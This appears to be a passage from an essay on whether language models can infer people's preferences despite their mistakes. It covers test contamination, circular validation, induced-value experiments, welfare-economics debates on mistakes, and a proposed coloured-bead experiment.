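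Random sampling is useful when researchers can list all the problems that interest them. Hullman and colleagues describe how Manning and Horton defined a large set of games by varying features such as the number of players, then drew games at random. They used some of these games to choose the best prompts and others to measure accuracy. The measured accuracy is valid for the whole set even if the model has memorized some of the games, because the sample contains a representative share of the memorized ones. It is not evidence of accuracy on decisions outside the set.

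Testing a model on data collected after its training ended can rule out recall of both the items and the results. This test is most secure for models with published weights, because those weights never change. Developers of closed models may not disclose their training data and may update the models later. Even with a reliable cutoff, recognition remains possible, because a framing experiment from last month may closely resemble those in old textbooks.

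Unpublished studies and confidential records offer similar protection if researchers can show that nobody released them earlier in a talk, draft or dataset. They may lose this protection once researchers send them to a closed model, because the text may enter a later model's training data.

Effects that reverse a textbook bias are a good way to test whether a model is only recognizing published experiments. In the earlier example, people who learned about a rare loss from experience gave it too little weight instead of too much, so a model that applied the textbook bias for described gambles would get their choices wrong. But psychologists have published that reversal too, so a convincing test needs a new one. It also needs more than two options or a comparison of exact probabilities. With only two options, people who depart from the textbook bias may be choosing the better option, so a model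 could predict their choices correctly just by calculating expected values.

When a model's training data is public and searchable, researchers can check whether it contains a particular experiment. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes the training text of its OLMo models. A search can find exact wording but may miss a paraphrase or a summary of the result. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) recommends that social scientists start with small, open models because others can reproduce the work. But conclusions about a small model may not apply to the closed models that people use.

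Researchers can also ask a model whether it remembers a result before asking for a prediction. Vivalt's models flagged no results in the papers she used, but they flagged some in papers she had excluded because of earlier public disclosure, so the question can catch leaks. It can't rule them out, because a model may have learned from a paper without being able to report it.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model recalled the result. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test based on biomedical studies, had GPT-6 Sol guess findings from the research question alone. The model predicted a significant effect for 80% of all papers, and for 61% of those that had found none. It could therefore match many published findings just by usually predicting an effect. Excluding everything that a model guesses correctly would remove these lucky matches and any findings it had worked out from how people behave,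 as well as the results it recalled.

### Knowledge that transfers

A model that learned about biases from papers may still predict how people behave, just as a student who has only read about loss aversion may correctly predict that a neighbour will refuse to sell a falling share. To be useful for inferring preferences, the model must be able to apply this knowledge to new situations, including those where the bias is weak or absent.

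One way to find out would be to train two copies of an open model, leaving research on human judgement and choice out of one copy's training text. Researchers would then compare how well the two copies predict people's choices in published experiments and in new everyday decisions, using choices collected after training. The decisions should include cases where a textbook bias appears, disappears and reverses. The table shows how to interpret the main outcomes.

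| Advantage of the copy trained on the research | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| On published experiments only | It recalls results or recognizes experiments |
| On published experiments and new decisions | It learned something from the research that transfers |
| On neither, though both copies predict well | Ordinary writing was enough to teach them about these errors |

The test would be expensive, and no filter could remove every mention of the research, since novels and newspapers also discuss famous biases. A cheaper version would test an existing model on the new decisions and compare it with a simple rule that applies each textbook bias at its usual strength. If the model predicted better than the rule, especially where the bias was weak or reversed, it must be using more than the textbook answer. This wouldn't show whether the extra knowledge came from research or from ordinary writing,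 but an observer who only needs good predictions doesn't need to know the source.

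## How can inferred preferences be checked when true preferences cannot be observed?

Researchers can check an inferred preference when something other than the person's choices sets the person's goal, such as a payment or the rules of a game. When the inference is about a person's own values, researchers can usually check only part of it, such as whether the person misunderstood the options.

Checking inferred preferences is circular without an independent source of evidence about what people really want. To score a model's inferences, researchers need to know people's true preferences, which they usually work out from people's choices after leaving out those they consider mistaken. The economist Douglas Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, points out that most studies implicitly define a mistaken choice as one that conflicts with true preferences. Researchers therefore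 can't identify the mistakes without already knowing the preferences they are trying to find.

Suppose a person eats chocolate on most evenings but orders fruit when choosing a week ahead. One researcher treats the advance orders as the true preference, while another treats the evening choices as true. If a language model infers a preference for fruit, the first researcher will count it as correct and the second will not. Each has measured only whether the inference matches their own assumption about which choices were mistakes.

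Advance orders are not a neutral standard either. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who ordered in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, chose unhealthy snacks more often than those who ordered after lunch, even for delivery at the same hour. Discussing this experiment in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept that the time of ordering is a poor reason to choose differently. But this doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the better choice.

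### Simulated people and human raters

Researchers can check inferred preferences on simulated people, because the programmer knows their reward functions. But the programmer also chooses what mistakes the simulated people make, so a successful test shows only that an observer can infer preferences from behavior with those kinds of mistakes.

This kind of check is most circular when the same language model both simulates people and infers their preferences. Suppose that people who prefer fruit actually take chocolate eight times in ten when it is within reach, but the model predicts that they take it only twice. If the model simulates ten evenings for a person who prefers fruit, that person takes chocolate about twice. The model then infers a preference for fruit with odds of 4,096 to 1 and passes the test. But when a real person who prefers fruit takes chocolate eight times, the model wrongly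 infers a preference for chocolate with the same odds.

Human raters can share a model's assumptions too. In the experiment with candies and electric shocks, people and GPT-4o both treated someone else's choices as nearly rational, and ranked the choices between candies in much the same way. If researchers had scored GPT-4o against those people's judgements, it would have done almost perfectly even if the person choosing the candies had misread the labels. Adding raters would make their combined judgement more consistent, but no more accurate if they all made the same assumption.

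### Goals set by payment

When true preferences cannot be observed, experimenters can assign people goals. The economist Vernon Smith set out the theory behind this method, called induced value, in *Experimental economics* (1976). In a typical experiment, the experimenter promises to buy a worthless token from a participant for $10, and the participant keeps the difference between $10 and the price they paid for it. Someone who pays $12 loses $2. The experimenter can call this a mistake by assuming only that the participant prefers more money to less.

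The payment also has to matter more to participants than anything else at stake, such as fairness, so tasks that affect nobody else are safer. Attitudes to risk are another difficulty, because turning down a gamble need not be a mistake. Experimenters can avoid this problem by fixing the prize and having participants choose between different chances of winning it. Anyone who wants the prize should then prefer the higher chance, however they feel about risk.

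Induced value gives researchers known preferences to check inferences against, without relying on anyone's choices. But it covers only goals that an experimenter can pay for. Participants also know exactly what their goal is, so the method can't test how well a model infers the preferences of people who are still finding out what they like.

### Games with a known aim

The rules of chess define the goal, so Rawat and Rust use the game as an example of a known reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Chess programs play much better than people, so they can estimate how much each move reduces the player's expected result.

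In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a chess program that predicts the moves people make instead of looking for the best ones. They trained separate versions on online games by players at different skill levels. Maia predicted human moves much better than ordinary chess programs, and each version was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on. People's chess errors are therefore regular enough to learn, and they change predictably with skill.

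An observer who wants to infer a chess player's goal needs to know how errors depend on skill. Suppose a father who wants to lose to his daughter gives away his queen in 30% of games. Among fathers who want to win, strong players lose the queen by accident in 0.5% of games and weak players in 5%. If the father loses his queen, the odds that he wants to lose become 60 times as high if he is a strong player, but only 6 times as high if he is a weak one.

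Maia can estimate the accidents but not the deliberate losses, because nearly everyone in its training games was trying to win. Those games would also make a poor test of goal inference, since a model that always answered "wants to win" would almost always be right. Researchers would have to add games with other aims, perhaps by paying some players to lose or to force a draw. They would also have to decide carefully what counts as a mistake, because a move that loses to perfect play may set a trap that most human opponents fall into.

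### Choices that people revise

Another possibility is to let people identify their own mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave participants incentives to report which general rules, or axioms, they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that conflicted with those rules. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms of choice theory and revised their choices to fit.

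In this method, the participant, not the researcher, sets the standard. But a rule may show that two choices conflict without showing which to change. The Allais paradox is an example. In the version Infante and colleagues describe, a person chooses first between Gambles 1 and 2, then between Gambles 3 and 4. The table shows what each gamble pays if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the outcome.

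| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose Gambles 1 and 4. The gambles in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and in exactly the same way, so standard theory allows only 1 and 3 or 2 and 4, without favoring either pattern. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, also chose 1 and 4 at first. After laying the gambles out by ticket, he switched from 4 to 3 and decided that he had corrected an error. Someone else who first chose 1 and 4 might switch from 1 to 2 instead. A language model that was given only the original choices and inferred that the person was cautious would be right about Savage but wrong about this other person.

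People may also revise a choice because an experimenter has drawn attention to it. Researchers can check for this by inviting participants to reconsider some choices that break no rule. If people change these as often as the choices that do break a rule, the revisions are not evidence of mistakes.

### Changing the conditions

A preference should stay the same when only the circumstances change, so researchers can test an inferred preference by using it to predict behaviour in new conditions. The advance order for fruit was one such test. Another would be to move the chocolate from the counter to a high cupboard. If the person then ate much less of it, that would suggest they had been eating it on impulse. Researchers can also vary payment, wording or time pressure. An observer who has mistaken an error for a preference will tend to predict that the behaviour will continue after the cause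 of the error is removed.

This test doesn't require knowing the person's true preferences, but it doesn't fully separate preferences from mistakes. The person may like chocolate best but find the cupboard too much trouble. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to behaviour under all conditions together, so even when the predictions are perfect, more than one combination of preferences and mistakes can explain the behaviour.

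Bernheim gives an example in which two economists agree on every prediction about what people will choose but disagree about what is good for them. Both accept that people choose the option with the highest s among those whose u is above some threshold. One says that u is utility and s is how noticeable an option is, so people take the most noticeable option that is good enough. The other says that s is utility and u is noticeability, so people take the best of the options they notice. An assistant shopping for someone should look for a high u on the first account and a high s on the second, but it cannot determine which account is right from any record of purchases.

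### Choices that rest on a misunderstanding

Welfare economists face the same problem because they want to judge policies by people's own preferences while allowing for mistakes. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel treat x as better for a person than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. When the person's choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel accept that the answer is unclear. For instance, if the amount someone would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is asked, the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them.

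Bernheim and Rangel narrow these ranges by discarding suspect choices, which people make when they fail to take in or process the relevant information. In their best-known example, an American visitor to London looks left, sees no traffic and steps in front of a bus coming from the right, a choice that doesn't show the visitor wanted to be hit.

In his 2016 paper, Bernheim uses this to define a mistake without circularity. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options, despite having the information to understand them, and would have chosen differently had they understood. In his example, Norma has looked into a red box containing apples and a yellow box containing pears. She later misremembers the pears as bananas and takes the yellow box because she prefers bananas to apples. A researcher can check whether she misunderstood by asking her what is in the boxes. If she would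 take the red box after looking again, her original choice was a mistake. If she also prefers pears to apples, her choice was not a mistake, even though she misremembered what was in the yellow box.

Regret alone is weaker evidence. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had taken the red one, she may just have changed her mind, and Bernheim sees no reason to favour her later view over her earlier one. But if she says she forgot about the pears, she has identified the error. He is also sceptical about asking people to choose between two ways of making a decision, because their answer is another choice, made under its own conditions.

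This definition lets researchers check some inferences about people's own preferences. A traveller who overlooks a baggage fee can choose again after seeing the full price, and researchers can test whether a language model predicts the informed choice from the original one. But the definition doesn't cover someone who eats chocolate on impulse while knowing what the options are. Bernheim makes an exception for drug addiction, citing evidence that addictive substances disrupt the brain's system for learning which cues predict rewards, but he doesn't extend it to temptation in general. Economists often treat long-term plans as the true preference, but one could also hold that happiness lies in living for the moment and that people think too much about the future. In support of this second view, Bernheim notes that people on their deathbeds tend to regret having worked too hard.

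On this approach, a researcher would probably keep both the evening choices and the advance orders, and conclude that neither snack is clearly better for the person. A language model that confidently answered either "fruit" or "chocolate" would then be wrong, so a fair test has to let models answer that a preference is unsettled.

### Mistakes that bets reveal

*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) uses bets to find out what people believe, so that false beliefs can be separated from preferences. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads six times in a row. A person can bet that the next flip will be heads, which pays $1 with probability 0.55 if they are right, or tails, which pays $1 with probability 0.45 if they are right. The bet on heads wins 27.5% of the time and the bet on tails 22.5%. Someone who bets on tails must think that the probability of tails is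 at least 0.55, as long as they want the dollar and don't care how the coin lands. They believe that tails is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy.

Someone who knows about this mistake can identify a preference that they would miss if they assumed people were rational. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* gives an example in which a person who has just seen a coin land heads three times can choose between two gambles on the next flip.

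| | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen gamble | 4 apples | 4 oranges |
| Rejected gamble | 5 oranges | 5 apples |

This choice makes no sense to an observer who assumes the person knows the coin is fair, because the rejected gamble offers more of both fruits with the same probabilities. An observer who knows the person expects tails can see that they are giving up a fifth piece of fruit to get oranges, and infers that they prefer oranges. A language model with a usable model of human error should reach the same conclusion.

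Bets can also reveal people's mistakes about their own future behaviour. People can bet on what they will choose next week, with a small prize if they are right. If hungry people bet on a full meal and satisfied people bet on a starter, but both then choose according to how hungry they are at the time, their forecasts were wrong. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study by Louis Giordano and colleagues that suggests people make such errors. Experienced heroin users would pay less for a future dose of a substitute drug when they were satisfied than when they were craving it, although the future situation was the same. Researchers could use similar bets to find out whether the workers who ordered Mars bars late in the afternoon had misjudged what they would want a week later.

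The method assumes that people's desire for money doesn't depend on how the coin lands. A sceptic could reply that the person enjoys betting against streaks and has made no mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that for any combination of behaviour and welfare, some rational model fits, but they object that the sceptic's theory is contrived and gives little guidance about other situations. Their objection is convincing for coins but less so for temptation. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who would be happier without access to sweets but never gives up that access. That person may wrongly expect to resist, or may correctly foresee that locking the sweets away would feel like admitting weakness. In simple settings, the two explanations predict the same choices.

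### Is there a consistent preference to recover?

Infante and colleagues question whether there is always a true preference behind the mistakes. They use the term "preference purification" for trying to work out what a person would choose if their reasoning had no flaws. In their view, this treats the person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists give psychological explanations for the faults, but not for how the inner agent arrives at a complete and consistent set of preferences.

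An experiment in which students put a value on a coffee mug illustrates the problem. The median was $7.12 among students who had been given the mug and could sell it back, and $3.12 among those choosing between the mug and money. Being told that you own a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. But the experiment doesn't show whether the first group valued the mug too highly or the second group valued it too little.

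Better reasoning might not settle such cases. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then suppose that he has unlimited information, memory, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but he may not be able to work out by reasoning how to weigh one against the other. If he can't, he makes no mistake in reasoning by following his inclination to take whichever is in front, so his choices could still depend on the display.

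Bernheim's approach can accommodate this, because it doesn't assume that true preferences exist. He thinks people probably weigh the different parts of an experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and may do so differently each time. The drawback is that his method often can't rank the options. Thoma (2020) also argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework is defensible against the criticism, provided economists rethink why they defer to people's choices.

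Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification itself by basing it on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how the person reasons). This removes the need for an inner agent, but it may not tell a researcher what to look for, since Savage could have made his choices fit together in two ways.

The critics have maintained their charge. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues replied to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had endorsed a form of purification. Sugden later defended the charge again, along with his own proposal to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) responded to Sugden and described some limitations of that proposal.

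Both sides accept that some choices are mistakes. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy companies that sell the same product at different tariffs. It is safe to assume that customers would rather pay less, so those who choose a more expensive tariff have made a mistake. The tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever anyone thinks of them, but apples and Mars bars have no such independent ranking. Experimenters create such a ranking when they pay participants to pursue an assigned goal, so even someone who rejects purification could accept the results of a test with assigned goals.

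### A test with coloured beads

A test of this kind could use two bowls of beads. The small bowl contains 1 red bead and 9 white ones, and the large bowl contains 8 red and 92 white. The experimenters randomly assign red to half the participants and white to the other half. Each participant chooses a bowl, a computer draws one bead from it, and the participant wins $10 if the bead is their colour. Participants assigned red should choose the small bowl, which gives them a 10% chance of winning instead of 8%, and those assigned white should choose the large one, which gives them 92% instead of 90%.

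People often choose the bowl with more winning beads even when it gives them a lower chance of winning, an error called ratio bias. The large bowl has more beads of both colours, so the bias draws people towards it whichever colour they need. Someone who needs red can therefore make the same choice by mistake that someone who needs white makes correctly, just as an impulsive person who prefers fruit can make the same evening choices as someone who prefers chocolate.

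The experimenters would vary the numbers of beads and the conditions of choice: some participants would have only a few seconds, some would see percentages, and some would find one bowl already selected or have to choose from memory. The bias should be weak in some conditions, so that a model can't succeed by applying the textbook result everywhere. Participants would learn whether they had won only at the end, because earlier feedback would reveal their colour to the model. A few easy choices between bowls of the same size would show whether participants had understood the task and wanted the prize. To limit leakage, the experimenters would collect all the choices after the language model's training.

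The language model would see the bowls, the conditions and a participant's choices, but not the participant's colour. For each choice, it would estimate the probability that a red player and a white player would make it. Bayes' rule would then combine these estimates, starting from even odds, which are correct here because the assignment was random. A Boltzmann model would do the same job for comparison, and so would a fitted bias model such as

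P(large bowl) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bΔ + k)))

Δ is how much the large bowl raises the player's chance of winning, and is negative if the large bowl lowers that chance. As before, b sets how reliably people choose the better option, while k sets how strongly they are drawn to the large bowl. Setting k to zero gives the Boltzmann model. The researchers would estimate b and k from a separate group of participants whose colours they knew.

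Suppose that, when hurried, red players choose the large bowl 60% of the time and white players 90%. The bias model can match both figures, with k = 1.3 and bΔ at −0.9 for red players and 0.9 for white players. The Boltzmann model must give the better bowl the same probability for everyone, and its best fit is 0.65, because red players choose that bowl 40% of the time and white players 90%. The table shows what each model infers from ten typical choices. The last row gives each model's negative log-likelihood for the players' real colours.

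| Player | Times large bowl chosen | Fitted bias model | Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 of 10 | 22 to 1 for red | 3.4 to 1 for white |
| White | 9 of 10 | 9.6 to 1 for white | 140 to 1 for white |
| Average score | | 0.07 | 0.75 |

The Boltzmann model classifies the red player as white and scores worse than the 0.69 that guessing would give. The bias model does very well because the researchers fitted it to this exact situation. A language model is more likely to be useful where nobody has fitted a formula, so the main comparison should use conditions absent from the fitting data, such as the bowl that is already selected. The researchers should run the language model once without examples, to test what it learned in pretraining, and once with the same examples used to fit the other models.

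The researchers would then change the incentives or conditions and have each model predict the next choices from what it had inferred. They might raise the prize to $50, remove the time limit, or announce that the two colours had swapped. With more time, many red players should move to the small bowl. An observer who had mistaken them for white players would expect them to stay with the large one. The researchers would score these predictions by negative log-likelihood as well.

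Researchers should decide in advance what would count as failure. A reasonable rule is that the language model fails if, in the new conditions, it recovers the assigned colours no better than the Boltzmann model or no better than guessing. It also fails if it recovers the colours but predicts the changed choices no better than the Boltzmann model, because it then doesn't usefully describe how people's goals lead to their choices. If it beats the Boltzmann model but not the bias model, it captures something about human error, but a formula with two numbers works at least as well. Only a language model that beats both would be worth using in situations for which nobody has a formula.

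The researchers should also use pilot data to settle the wording of the prompts, so that they can't reword them later to improve a failed model's score. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 across participants, about 200 participants would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1.

### From assigned goals to people's own

A language model that passed the bead test would have shown it can tell a few known goals apart when people make mistakes in pursuing them. In ordinary life, nobody supplies a list of possible goals, and the right one may be missing from the observer's own list. The test also leaves out temptation, because nothing in it makes players want to lose. Failure would be more likely than success to generalize to ordinary life, because a model that can't recover a simple goal from ten choices between bowls is unlikely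 to do better at inferring someone's goals from their career.

Tests based on mistakes about facts could come closer to measuring people's own values. Researchers could have people make real purchases in which some of them overlook a fee, then point out the fee and let them choose again. The language model would see only the original purchase and would have to predict the informed choice. The shoppers would be pursuing their own goals, and under Bernheim's definition, their informed choice would count as the correct answer.

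In cases of temptation, no measure of people's true preferences would satisfy everyone. Researchers could ask people to set themselves a goal, such as eating less chocolate, and score the model against it, but this assumes that the plan is what the person really wants. It is more honest to report one score that treats plans as the true preferences and another that treats choices in the moment as the true preferences. If a model's inferences match people's plans 80% of the time and their choices in the moment 25% of the time, users can see that it favors plans and decide whether they agree with that standard.

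Sometimes an assistant could not work out what to do even from a complete record of choices made without mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who always shares with others when given the opportunity. This person may enjoy sharing, or may share only to avoid guilt and would be happier if the opportunity never arose. An assistant that decides which requests for money to pass on to this person needs to know which is true, but the record of giving is the same in both cases.
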